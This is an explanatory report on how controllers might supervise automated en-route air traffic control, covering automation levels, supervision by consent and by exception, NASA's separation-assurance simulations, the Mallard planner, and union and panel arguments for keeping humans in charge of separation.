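# The Human Supervisor of Automated Air Traffic: Exception Flags, AI-Generated Intent Displays and Training

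## What air traffic controllers do and what a machine could take over

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft apart and traffic moving. Tower controllers manage runways and taxiways, approach controllers line up aircraft arriving at and leaving an airport, and en-route controllers guide them in between, mostly by radar. En-route work is a natural candidate for automation. The National Research Council observed in *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of the job, that en-route aircraft change altitude less often than those near airports, and that controllers can rely more on longer-range plans and less on quick reactions.

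If software gave the instructions that en-route controllers now give by radio, the controller would become a supervisor who oversees the automation controlling the traffic. (In today's control rooms, "supervisor" usually means the shift manager.) How much work the controller would still have depends on what the job involves now.

### One flight through one sector

En-route controllers work in sectors, which are blocks of airspace, often oddly shaped. Each sector has a floor and a ceiling, so one team may be handling aircraft directly above another team's. In Europe two people usually run a sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. The planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors on how each aircraft will enter and leave, plans the traffic inside the sector, and backs up the executive. Finck's *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams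 into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, puts the average load at 10 to 15 aircraft per controller. When traffic grows, managers split the sector, but every split adds a boundary to coordinate across and leaves less room for turning aircraft. Splitting therefore eventually stops helping, and this limit, together with a shortage of controllers, is a large part of the reason for automating.

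All controllers must maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. In en-route radar airspace this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, and most of a controller's skill lies in finding conflicts early.

A training example in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) shows the sequence. The paper comes from NATS, the British air traffic control provider, with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Two flights, BAW123 and AEU666, are on crossing paths, and BAW123 needs to climb. Suppose BAW123 is cruising at 30,000 feet and has to leave the sector at 36,000, while AEU666 crosses ahead of it at 34,000.

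Before BAW123 arrives, the planning controller agrees with the previous sector where the aircraft will cross the boundary and at what level. As the flight gets close, that sector's controller offers it electronically, and the receiving controller accepts it with a keypress once the sector has room. The pilot then changes radio frequency and calls in.

By then software has probably marked the crossing with AEU666. Finck describes three layers of conflict detection in use today:

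- A medium-term tool looks up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead, using flight plans and the instructions controllers have entered.
- A tactical tool looks 5 to 8 minutes ahead and shows whether a particular instruction would solve the problem.
- The short-term conflict alert looks 1 to 2 minutes ahead, using surveillance data, and serves as a safety net.

When two jets fly head-on at 480 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles a minute, so a warning one minute before they lose separation comes when they are about 21 nautical miles apart.

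The executive could now clear BAW123 all the way to 36,000 feet and turn one of the aircraft later. NATS teaches its trainees a more careful method, in which separation should hold even if the controller never issues another instruction. So the executive clears BAW123 to 33,000 feet, 1,000 feet below AEU666, and then turns AEU666 to pass behind. Once the sideways distance is assured, BAW123 can climb the rest of the way. If the radio had failed after the first call, the two aircraft would still have passed each other safely. This matters for automation because traffic handled this way stays safe for a while with nobody acting on it. Software could work the same way, or it could plan tighter solutions that depend on its next instruction arriving on time.

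The pilot reads the instruction back and the controller listens for mistakes. The National Research Council noted that pilots sometimes read back wrongly and controllers sometimes miss the error. Busy controllers also tend to talk faster than pilots can comfortably follow. The executive controller therefore watches whether BAW123 levels off at 33,000 feet, since pilots occasionally climb through an assigned level. Meanwhile, other pilots ask for smoother air or a better tailwind, and granting a request can create the next conflict.

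Near the far boundary, the sequence runs in reverse. Once BAW123 has reached the agreed exit level and the next sector has accepted it, the executive controller gives the pilot a new frequency, and the next sector takes over responsibility for the flight.

Software already tracks the aircraft, projects their paths, raises alerts and passes flight data from sector to sector. People still choose the instructions and give them, and a machine could take over these two steps. Other parts of the job may be harder to automate. NATS grades its trainees on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and "human factors", such as attitude and resilience after a mistake. When Carvell and colleagues adapted the course to test AI agents, they left out communication and human factors. Controllers also have to handle equipment failures, when they fall back on prepared procedures and give up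 some efficiency, often by spacing the aircraft further apart.

Controllers call their grasp of all this "the picture". Researchers call it situation awareness, which means knowing what the traffic is doing and what it will do next. A controller relieving a colleague has to learn where each aircraft is, which actions are pending and which distant conflicts can still wait. Errors are more likely in the first minutes after taking over.

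### Minutes and months

Everything the executive did for BAW123 was tactical control, meaning instructions on heading, level or speed that keep aircraft apart over the next few minutes. Traffic managers at the centres, a national or European flow unit and airline dispatchers handle strategic planning, which covers the period from about half an hour to months ahead. They arrange routes, schedules and traffic volumes so that no sector or airport gets more aircraft than it can handle, mainly by holding aircraft on the ground.

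The line between the two is a bit blurred in practice. The planning controller works close to it, and Finck describes a proposed "extended" planner who would look 15 to 40 minutes ahead and thin out the traffic before it reaches the executive. But a wrong heading is much more dangerous than a poor flow forecast. A poor forecast causes delays or, at worst, an overloaded sector in which controllers can still separate the aircraft, while a wrong heading can bring two aircraft too close within minutes.

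In the American flow system of the 1990s, the central command post mostly left local centres to settle their own bottlenecks, but had to "jump into the loop" when severe weather closed an airport or a power failure hit a major facility. According to the National Research Council, no accident had ever resulted from the effects of such events on the flow system. This was roughly supervision by exception, and it worked, but the staff had extra time because they could keep departures on the ground while they discussed the problem by telephone. An executive controller with two aircraft converging does not have that time, so the record provides little evidence about tactical control.

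### Who decides at each level of automation

Europe has a published plan for moving tactical work to machines. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), the agreed programme for modernising air traffic management (ATM) in Europe, describes a 2045 in which people perform only the tasks too complex for automation. Its appendix, the *Automation roadmap*, sets out a different human role at each level of automation.

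| Level and human role | Who detects | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, enhanced decision-maker | Automation sets out the feasible options | The controller | The controller | No need: the controller makes every decision |
| 2, director | Automation, which also works out the best solution | The controller, who accepts or improves it | The controller, or the system after approval | The controller has the final say |
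| 3, supervisor | Automation for the traffic assigned to it, the controller for the rest | The same split; the controller chooses what to assign | The same split | The controller |
| 4, safeguarder | Automation, including signs that it is nearing its own limits | Automation | Automation | The human, as overseer; the system can also suggest a return to level 3 or lower |

The roadmap describes these roles in prose, so sorting them into four columns takes some interpretation, mainly about who transmits the instruction at level 2 and how a person would step in at level 4. The roadmap uses "supervisor" only for level 3, but a safeguarder also oversees automation that controls traffic, so both are supervisors in the ordinary sense.

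The main difference between levels 3 and 4 is who sets the boundary between the automation's work and the controller's. At level 3, the controller chooses which aircraft the automation will guide and can overrule it based on information the software lacks. At level 4, the software must detect when it is approaching its design limits (the bounds of the conditions in which its makers have shown that it works) and then propose handing some control back. If it fails to detect those limits, it sends no such message. The message is an exception flag, which calls for human attention because of a conflict, a deviation from plan or a limit of the system.

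The roadmap also describes a level 4 system as running "under the supervision of the human", yet has the automation request human supervision when a situation gets too complex for it. If the human is already supervising, it isn't clear what the request adds. Perhaps the drafters meant that the human watches loosely until asked to watch more closely. Either way, the roadmap doesn't specify how closely a safeguarder should follow the traffic when it is light, even though this matters a great deal.

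The dates are ambitious. Europe is to be at level 0 in 2030, with AI gradually coming in as support, and at level 2 in 2035. By 2045 it is to be at level 4 for certain phases of flight, dropping to a lower level whenever a situation falls outside the system's scope. Level 3 has no milestone year. Controllers' licences would also change, with competence tied more to operating the system than to knowing particular sectors.

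### The same conflict, by consent and by exception

Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only after the human approves. Level 2 is a form of this. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the human intervenes, which is how level 4 works and how level 3 works for any traffic the controller has handed over.

In the earlier example, suppose the software detects the conflict between BAW123 and AEU666 twelve minutes ahead and chooses the same solution, turning AEU666 to pass behind BAW123. Suppose it can also send instructions straight to the cockpit by data link, a text channel between the ground and the aircraft.

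When the machine needs the controller's consent, the proposed turn stays on their screen until they approve it, change it (for example, by stopping BAW123 at 33,000 feet) or reject it. If the controller is busy and doesn't answer, AEU666 flies straight on and the conflict gets nearer.

Under management by exception, the screen shows the turn and when the software will send it. Unless the controller cancels it, the software sends the message at that time, the pilot acknowledges, and AEU666 turns, even if the controller is too busy to respond. But suppose the pilot asked by radio a minute ago to stay clear of a thunderstorm, the turn leads towards it, and the software has no record of the request. The controller will cancel the turn only if they remember the call and look at the proposal in time.

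If the supervisor doesn't respond, management by consent leaves the conflict unsolved, while management by exception lets the machine's solution go ahead, good or bad. Consent requires some attention for every conflict, which limits how much traffic one person can handle. Exception frees that attention but relies on the supervisor to catch the occasional bad instruction among many good ones. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a controller who has approved two hundred sound proposals in a row may approve the next without really checking it (usually called automation bias), and that kind of approval offers very little protection.

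Both arrangements, especially management by exception, run into the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor a task instead of doing it lose awareness of it and, over time, the skill to do it. Controllers build much of their mental picture of the traffic by making decisions, so they may lose some of that picture when a machine decides for them. A colleague going off shift can also explain what is pending, but a failing system may not be able to.

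### Where things stood in late 2026

By then, AI was used in flow planning, while people still made the tactical decisions in ordinary service. Carvell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no system in operation automated controllers' decisions, and that existing tools predict paths and identify conflicts without suggesting what to do. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* likewise says that current aids go no further than detecting conflicts. It describes a planned system that would propose solutions and sometimes carry them out.

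News from the last weeks of the year fits that account. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was extending SMART, its AI-supported flow-planning tool, to all 22 en-route centres, with local managers deciding whether to follow its recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer that leaves separation to controllers. At a EUROCONTROL meeting in November, companies and control agencies showed delay forecasts, tools for matching traffic to capacity, digital assistants and software that catches readback errors (Corry, 2026, *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*). The sessions stressed keeping people at the centre of decisions. On 1 December, an American provider of control towers announced plans to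 use AI for transcribing radio calls, investigating incidents and training controllers (Ryan, 2026, *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*).

Europe also had a long way to go. The Master Plan phase due by 2035 brings in higher levels of automation support, and 8 per cent of its available solutions were being rolled out when the SESAR Joint Undertaking published the plan's 2025 edition. If Carvell and colleagues are right about the systems in operation, nobody yet supervises automated separation as a regular job, so evidence on how well people would do it has to come from simulators, trials and other kinds of work.

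## The case for supervising by exception

The argument for supervising by exception starts from a limit on human attention. In *Transforming the NAS*, a NASA design paper on the future of the American airspace system, Heinz Erzberger wrote that a controller can safely monitor about 15 aircraft in a sector. He cited a preliminary study in which en-route airspace could hold several times today's traffic if the legal separation minimum were the only constraint. Dividing airspace into smaller sectors no longer helps much in crowded regions, and he expected advisory tools to bring only small gains. On this view, doubling the traffic requires software to solve routine conflicts by itself and leave the rest to a person.

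The work also grows faster than the traffic. Fifteen aircraft make 105 possible pairs, and thirty make 435. Most pairs never come near each other, but conflicts rise in a similar way. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) describes NASA runs in which about a third more traffic raised the average number of conflicts per half hour from 69 to 113. Across the four sectors, 113 conflicts is nearly one per sector per minute. A controller working by consent would have to check a proposed solution almost every minute, on top of other work. This may be the best argument for exception over consent, because it holds even if the software's proposals are excellent.

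The amount of extra capacity needed is less certain. Erzberger, writing in the mid-2000s, expected demand to at least double by 2020. A few years later the FAA forecast growth of 25 per cent by 2020 and just over 50 per cent by 2030. Prevot, Mercer and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, cited that forecast and conceded that the American system as a whole might never need to handle two or three times as much traffic. They argued that extra capacity would still help locally, because holding flights back from congested sectors can badly disrupt airline schedules.

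### From AERA to the Advanced Airspace Concept

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the FAA, explored the idea before NASA did. Its AERA programme (for Advanced Automated En Route Air Traffic Control) examined whether a high level of automation could, from 2010 onwards, combine separation and flow management. The controller would become a "traffic manager". In *The Human Air Traffic Management Role in a Highly Automated Air Traffic System*, Klein offered hypotheses about the core tasks of that job and a plan for psychological research to examine them.

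Erzberger developed the Advanced Airspace Concept at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its main program, the Automated Trajectory Server, keeps a database of approved flight paths for all aircraft in the sector. It looks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and sends new paths straight to the cockpit by data link. A much simpler backup program, TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment), handles conflicts about three minutes away or less. Pilots can request a new route from the server without going through the controller.

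Controllers can also change routes, but they must submit each change to the server, which checks it before it takes effect. This reverses management by consent, since the software approves what the human proposes. Erzberger chose this design because several pilots and a controller might plan new routes at the same moment, and the paths stay compatible only if a single program checks them all. The FAA's plans at the time gave automation much less authority and did not allow a ground system to send separation instructions without a controller's explicit approval.

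### How the software works through a conflict

Erzberger's *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* describes the resolution method in detail. In the earlier example, BAW123 is climbing from 30,000 to 36,000 feet while AEU666 crosses at 34,000.

1. The software predicts where each aircraft will be, and when, from its flight plan, the winds and a model of how that aircraft type climbs, cruises and descends.
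2. It compares the predicted paths at each radar update, roughly every 12 seconds, and finds that BAW123 and AEU666 will lose separation in, say, 12 minutes. Normally it does nothing yet. Predictions that far ahead often turn out to be false alarms, so Erzberger set it to wait until 8 minutes remain.
3. It matches the conflict to one of 12 types, 8 of which involve at least one aircraft nearing its destination. The type determines which aircraft should preferably move, and how.
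4. It ranks the possible changes of level, route or speed. Changes that cause little delay and stay close to the flight plan come first. Where delay hardly matters, the ones a controller would typically choose come first. Only one aircraft moves, and it generally makes only one kind of change.
5. It computes a full flight path for the top option and checks that path against all other traffic for the next 12 minutes. Suppose a turn takes AEU666 clear of BAW123 but towards a third aircraft. The software then rejects the turn and tests the next option. It also rejects anything the aircraft can't fly, such as a climb above its ceiling.
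6. It sends the first option that passes. The pilot replies "will comply", and the software updates the database. The whole exchange should normally take less than two minutes.

If no option passes, the software tries again about every two minutes. With only one or two minutes left, it makes a last attempt in which the new path has to stay clear for just five minutes. After that, TSAFE takes over with a simple turn, climb or descent that provides about four more minutes but includes no route back to the flight plan.

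No step in this sequence requires a person. Erzberger wanted the method to handle every type of conflict without a controller's supervision, leaving people mainly to deal with other problems, such as aircraft that lose their data link. NASA's later simulations gave the controller a larger role by limiting what the software could send on its own. In *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, Mercer, Homola and colleagues describe the limits used in a 2012 simulation. A solution had to impose less than 90 seconds of delay, 60 degrees of turn, 2,200 feet of altitude change and 50 knots of speed change. If the software found no solution within those limits, it turned a box beside the conflict yellow and left the conflict to the controller.

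That yellow box is an exception flag. The limits that trigger it are based on how disruptive a solution would be, which isn't quite the same as how dangerous the situation is. As with the design limits at level 4, the software can't flag what it hasn't detected.

### What happened in NASA's simulations

Between 2007 and 2012, NASA's Airspace Operations Laboratory tested successive versions of this system with people. Software detected the conflicts in all the runs below. Traffic levels are given as multiples of what controllers handled at the time.

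| Simulation | Who worked the traffic | Traffic | What else was automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4 retired controllers and 5 students with aviation knowledge | 1, 2 and 3 times | Solutions, from fully manual to fully automatic |
| 2008 | Controllers, with some scripted abnormal events | 2 and 3 times | Most solutions; TSAFE in some runs |
| 2010, half-hour runs | 6 FAA managers with current radar skills and 4 retired controllers | 1.5 and 2 times | Solutions within set limits, and TSAFE |
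| 2010, three-hour runs | 12 controllers in rotation across 8 sectors | About 2 times on average | The same, with storms and arrival schedules |
| 2012 | 5 FAA managers, one per sector | 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times | More at each of four stages |

Homola (2008) gives the line-up for the first study, and Homola and colleagues summarise the results of the first two. In the 2007 study, automation improved safety and efficiency, especially in heavier traffic, and cut workload. In the 2008 study, the software resolved 98 per cent of the conflicts it handled with time to spare. Of the short-notice conflicts, 75 per cent ended without a loss of separation, and these conflicts remained the weak point in later runs.

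In the half-hour runs of 2010, controllers rated their workload every three minutes on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages stayed between 1.8 and 2.3. But aircraft lost separation 20 times, with 2 of those losses at 1.5 times normal traffic and 18 at double. Participants called the operation safe in 91 per cent of their ratings at 1.5 times normal traffic and 68 per cent at double. Most of TSAFE's manoeuvres took place in a small sector with many climbing and descending aircraft, although that sector ranked only third of the four in traffic. When software handles routine separation, the number of aircraft seems to matter less than how complex their paths are.

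*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) reports that in the hardest runs, which lasted three hours, one sector held more than 60 aircraft at its peak, against a normal limit of 18. The researchers had scripted the traffic so that 1,450 losses of separation would occur if nobody intervened, and 42 did. Preventing 97 per cent of the losses is impressive in a prototype, but no real control centre could accept 42 in twelve hours.

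Late or missed detection contributed to 64 per cent of the 42 losses, and controller error to 12 per cent. In another 12 per cent, the controller and the software issued conflicting solutions. (Some losses had several causes.) Prevot and colleagues concluded that the trouble lay mostly in the software and that better software and procedures would remove most of it. The people watching didn't catch the cases the software missed either, but the concept never relied on them to do so. Prevot and colleagues assigned monitoring, and even the last-resort safety net, to the automation. In 2012, NASA relieved controllers of accountability for losses that the software had failed to detect or flag.

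The 2012 simulation produced the best evidence for supervising by exception. Across its four stages, the software detected 2,323 conflicts, and 25 ended in a loss of separation. Fifteen of those came in the third stage, at one and a half times normal traffic, where controllers could ask the software for a solution but still had to deal with every conflict themselves. Mercer and colleagues suspected that the controllers were creating new conflicts as they solved old ones. The fourth stage, which ran by exception, had twice the traffic of the first but no more losses of separation, and average workload fell to just under 2, from nearly 3 in the other stages. Partial automation with extra traffic was worse than either extreme, and supporters can fairly cite this as evidence against automating only part of the job.

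Some of the improvement may be due to practice. Participants had confused the stages in rehearsals, so NASA ran them in a fixed order, and everyone reached the fourth stage after six days in the same airspace. The share of aircraft with data link also rose from stage to stage, from none to all, which may have contributed. Controllers rated their own situation awareness as high at the end, but experiments on monitoring and takeover would have to test whether people who feel well informed can actually take over.

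### A newer planner from Britain

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a program from Project Bluebird. This British partnership is also behind Carvell and colleagues' tests of AI agents. Mallard follows explicit rules instead of learning its behaviour from data, so a controller can trace why it chose a particular turn or climb. It also needs a different kind of airspace, in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided lanes.

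The lanes make the problem much smaller. With free headings in 5-degree steps, a controller can send an aircraft in 72 directions. Mallard mostly chooses between the centre of a route and a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. The two outer lanes are 7 miles apart, and each aircraft should stay within 1 mile of its lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between aircraft in opposite lanes. If the radio fails, an aircraft in a lane continues along a known route, while one on a heading keeps flying straight and may meet other traffic.

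Every few seconds, Mallard checks the aircraft in the sector and those due within 15 minutes. It starts with the plan that would be most efficient for each flight if there were no other traffic, and simulates up to an hour ahead. It repeats the simulation with different winds and slower pilots, and checks what would happen if radio contact failed for 15 minutes. Then it takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by how the two aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle between their headings and their relative speeds. There are 36 combinations, each with a ranked list of remedies. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, the first choice is to move both into parallel lanes. Lower options on the general list include a descent, a climb, an exchange of levels, and matching speeds so that one aircraft follows the other.

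After each trial remedy, Mallard simulates the whole sector again. If a new conflict appears, it looks for a remedy for that too, up to three remedies deep. If a chain fails, it backs up and tries another. It accepts the first plan that keeps all the aircraft apart. With five remedies per conflict, there are at most 125 complete chains to test. The search fails if a fourth conflict still needs solving. This limit may matter less than it seems, because a plan that has passed carries over to the next cycle, and Kent and colleagues note that the limit could be higher.

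Two other features make the plans steadier. Mallard ties instructions to positions instead of clock times ("turn back when the aircraft are 5 miles apart"), so a plan can still work if the wind changes. And after moving an aircraft to the right, Mallard can't move that aircraft back to the left until the original conflict has passed.

When every chain fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller at the same time. The supervisor therefore receives the hardest cases when the aircraft are already changing level. Kent and colleagues count any use of this fallback as a failure in their tests.

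The first results are encouraging but limited. British controllers and instructors reviewed example conflicts and found that Mallard's reasoning broadly matched their own, though they suggested changes to the rankings. Mallard also resolved isolated conflicts, without causing new ones, in a few of the simplest scenarios from Machine Basic Training, the version of the NATS course for AI agents. Kent and colleagues left success rates, fuel use and computing times to later work.

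They also describe Mallard as decision support and don't claim to have built an exception system. Their proposed working screen shows instructions for a controller to review and issue, which is closer to supervising by consent. Mallard supports the case for exception with some evidence that software can plan for a whole sector in terms that controllers recognise.

### What the supervisor would still do

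Supporters of supervising by exception want to move human effort from routine separation to work that needs judgement. In Erzberger's design, controllers replan the flow of traffic around storms, handle unusual events, and look after aircraft that have lost their data link or have other equipment failures. In NASA's simulations, controllers also handled arrival schedules and pilot requests that the software couldn't approve. Kent and colleagues would leave people to manage coordination, abnormal situations and the overall flow.

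If AEU666 had a seriously ill passenger and needed to land soon, the supervisor under the Advanced Airspace Concept would decide that it goes first and choose a new route, and the server would check that route against all other traffic before sending it. Someone also has to decide how much delay or detour the software may impose without human approval. The researchers chose those limits in the simulations, but in real service they would be a policy decision about which flights are delayed or rerouted to keep aircraft apart.

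The controllers in the three-hour runs would have divided the work between themselves and the software somewhat differently. They named tasks they would rather do themselves 17 times, and 13 of those answers included approving climbs and descents, a routine job that the concept gives to software. They also wanted to automate some of the jobs that the concept leaves to controllers. On 12 of the 13 occasions when they were asked what else to automate, they chose the tedious work of putting aircraft back on their routes after a TSAFE manoeuvre, and on 9 they chose reroutes for weather and arrival schedules.

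Weather is a difficult case because supporters often cite it as a task people should keep. With growing storms and heavy arrivals, aircraft spent 325 minutes inside storm cells, about half the 664 minutes the researchers had scripted to occur without rerouting. Prevot and colleagues responded by building more automatic help with weather routes. If software takes over each task that overloads the supervisor, people will do less and less of the work, and it's hard to say in advance which tasks they will keep.

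### Fewer controllers, or more traffic for each

Greater capacity per controller would also help a provider with too few staff, which could keep its airspace open if each person could oversee twice as many aircraft. Erzberger projected productivity gains of 10 to 30 per cent for an early version of his system, and more than 100 per cent for a mature version with better-equipped aircraft and three to five sectors merged into one. In Europe, the SESAR Joint Undertaking also expects automation to let controllers cover a wider area than they can now. A provider could then presumably move people to wherever the traffic was.

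These are projections, and the simulations support them only in part. One controller worked a sector with a limit of 36 aircraft instead of 18, at low workload. But NASA kept the same number of positions per sector, with a second controller assigned to each one, so it tested more traffic per person rather than fewer people.

Automation failure is the harder problem. If a person can safely monitor about 15 aircraft and the sector holds 36, the provider needs either spare controllers or a backup that keeps the aircraft apart while the traffic thins out. Spare controllers would cancel much of the saving. Erzberger chose a backup, which is one reason for TSAFE. So the staffing case depends at least as much on that independent safety layer as on the supervisor.

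### Is simulated traffic too tidy?

An obvious objection is that simulated traffic is more orderly than real traffic. In NASA's most automated runs, every aircraft had a working data link, most pilots sat at workstations and handled several flights each, and most runs lasted 40 minutes or less. Mallard's first scenarios were even more orderly.

Prevot designed the three-hour runs partly to answer this. Storms grew and decayed, changing shape and direction every six minutes, while the software's forecast assumed they would keep their shape and move in a straight line. Controllers handed over to one another after an hour, took breaks and came back. Participants called some quiet periods "dull and boring". Even so, flights stayed efficient, with an average detour of less than a mile in both light and heavy arrival traffic.

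Supporters can also cite Erzberger's test of TSAFE on recordings of actual losses of separation. TSAFE would have predicted the losses earlier than the alert then in use, and missed fewer of them. This tests detection on untidy traffic, but it can't show how controllers and pilots would have responded.

The longer runs also revealed problems that short ones would have missed. Losses of separation rose from 10 in the first hour to 12 in the second and 20 in the third. Thirty-one per cent occurred in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's shift, modestly more than those minutes' 22 per cent share of an hour. By 2012 the researchers were using a wider safety margin when searching for conflicts, 5.9 miles instead of 5, and the fully automated stage did well. But those runs lasted only 40 minutes each, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold through several hours of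 storms.

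## The case for keeping controllers in charge of separation

Most people who reject supervising by exception still want more automation. They would let software gather information and plan the traffic, while controllers keep deciding how to separate aircraft. Nick Daniels, president of the US National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), summed up this view in April 2026: "Humans will separate airplanes." According to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, he also wanted help with planning, because controllers had never had a system for managing the national airspace before the day begins.

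The US government takes the same position. When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy launched SMART, the FAA's flow-planning tool, in September, he said, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America," as Wilkinson reported in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (2026). SMART applies this division of labour.

### Why a person should decide

The oldest argument is that controllers know the traffic because they direct it. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council report written at the FAA's request, found fairly compelling evidence that people are less aware of changes others make than of changes they make themselves. It concluded that displaying the automation's actions is necessary but not sufficient, because people seem to need to make active choices to remember a system's state. In the earlier example,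 a controller who stops BAW123 at 33,000 feet has worked out that AEU666 is crossing at 34,000. Someone who watches software give the same instruction sees the same numbers but may not remember them.

Much of that evidence came from laboratories and cockpits, and the panel acknowledged that the link was less direct in air traffic control. But it cited one study of controllers that linked automatic updating of flight strips, the records they keep of each flight, to poorer awareness when the radar failed.

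The panel was especially concerned about recovery from failures. It compared the time controllers need to make the traffic safe again with the time available. Automation could increase the first and reduce the second, because controllers who are out of practice and less aware of the traffic respond more slowly, and denser traffic leaves them less time. Suppose controllers now need 40 seconds and have 90. If automation raises the time needed to 60 seconds and cuts the time available to 60, no margin is left. The panel called its own version of this relationship hypothetical. It also accepted that a lighter workload or better information could improve awareness, so the argument depends on which tasks the software takes over.

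The second argument is about responsibility. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) holds that a controller's responsibility should shrink as automation increases and the controller's ability to intervene declines. That seems fair, but in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), IFATCA also expects that a controller who rejects the software's advice as wrong would most likely be liable if the aircraft then lost separation, even if following the advice was optional. A controller who expects this has less freedom to overrule the software, so formally leaving the decision to a person doesn't guarantee that the person has real control.

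IFATCA also argues that people must remain part of the system to deal with "the situations that designers never anticipated". The 1998 panel gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control facility with a digger. The panel doubted that any reliability analyst would have foreseen this.

Software can fail in equally unexpected ways. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a flight with a simulated engine failure. The autopilot had already calculated how to level off, and it followed that calculation as if both engines had full power. The aircraft pitched up, lost speed and went out of control. The crash is good evidence that testing can miss a dangerous sequence of events, but weaker evidence for relying on people to step in, because the people on board didn't save the aircraft. People can handle surprises only if they understand the situation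 in time, so the argument again depends on awareness.

### How far the 1998 panel would automate

The panel divided automation into gathering information, choosing an action and carrying it out, and set a different limit for each. It graded the choice of action on a ten-level scale, shown here with the conflict between BAW123 and AEU666.

| Level | What the computer does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
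| 1 | Offers no help | The controller finds a solution unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every workable turn, climb and descent |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists two or three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen suggests turning AEU666 |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | The software sends the turn after a keypress |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes it in time | The software sends the turn in, say, 30 seconds unless the controller cancels it |
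| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The controller sees the turn afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The controller has to ask about the turn |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it judges this necessary | The controller may never hear of the turn |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the human | The controller plays no part |

The National Research Council panel accepted high levels of automation on this scale for tasks with little risk or uncertainty, such as handing an aircraft over to the next controller, where the result is easy to predict. An instruction to an aircraft is riskier, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. For such tasks, the panel recommended going no further than level 4. Management by consent is level 5 when the software sends the instruction itself, and management by exception begins at level 6.

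The panel gave even stricter advice on carrying out the action. When the software suggests a single solution, the panel said, the controller should implement it manually or by voice, because this encourages the controller to review it. A controller who has to say "turn right heading 120" over the radio has at least read the instruction. If a single key accepted and transmitted the suggestion, the controller could much more easily approve it without thinking.

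The panel would accept automation above this limit only if designers prevented the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and provided ways to recover from failures and resolve conflicts if aircraft lost separation. It also suggested that highly automated systems should let users adjust the amount of automation to their workload. Supporters of supervising by exception could accept these conditions and claim to meet them, so much of the disagreement is about whether anyone has shown that the conditions can be met.

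The panel was much more enthusiastic about automating the handling of information. Software could pick out the relevant aircraft, send each person the data they need, work out how long two aircraft have before they meet, and cross-check one sensor against another. It could also show how certain its results are and answer requests in ordinary language. This automation would relieve controllers of tasks that people do poorly, such as projecting several flight paths at once and holding many details in memory. Controllers would still solve unusual problems and negotiate with one another, which the panel thought people did best.

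The panel also listed watching for rare, unexpected events among human weaknesses. This is important to its case because supervising by exception gives people more of that work. Software has improved greatly since 1998, so the panel's doubts about software reliability are more outdated than its doubts about human monitoring.

Even information tools carry some risk. The panel warned that a planning tool could let more complex traffic into a sector while leaving the executive controller less aware of it, because someone else had made the changes. If the tool then failed, that controller would have to separate traffic they hadn't arranged. The National Research Council therefore recommended designing systems so that recovery wouldn't depend on skills likely to fade. Having controllers keep doing the work is one way to keep them in practice, but a backup that doesn't depend on those skills would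 also meet the recommendation.

### IFATCA's rules

IFATCA's policy on AI sets a similar limit. AI "should only be implemented as decision support systems", and must not replace the controller's decision. If the tools fail, a controller who is responsible for decisions should always be able to manage their airspace safely. IFATCA also wants a safety assessment of whether controllers could intervene during a disruption, given the airspace's capacity, the complexity of the traffic and the available backups. This last requirement is demanding because an airspace with the same software and staff could pass on a quiet morning but fail during the afternoon rush.

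The federation's broader automation policy dates from 1991. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) goes through its main requirements:

- The controller "shall remain the key element of the ATC system."
- Tools must let the controller "retain complete control of the control task", so that they can step in when events go beyond what the system was designed for.
- Total workload should not rise without proof that people and automation together can handle it safely, including in abnormal conditions.
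- Controllers should not be liable for errors in data they couldn't check, or for a loss of separation caused by an automated system's advice.

The review proposed mostly small changes. One would replace the aim that automation "enhance" job satisfaction with a duty to "take into account" job satisfaction, because controllers already enjoy the work and automation can easily make it duller. IFATCA also adopted a rule that developers keep AI systems human-centred throughout development. In 2025 its legal committee proposed adding that controllers must know their duties and that accountability for decisions must be clear.

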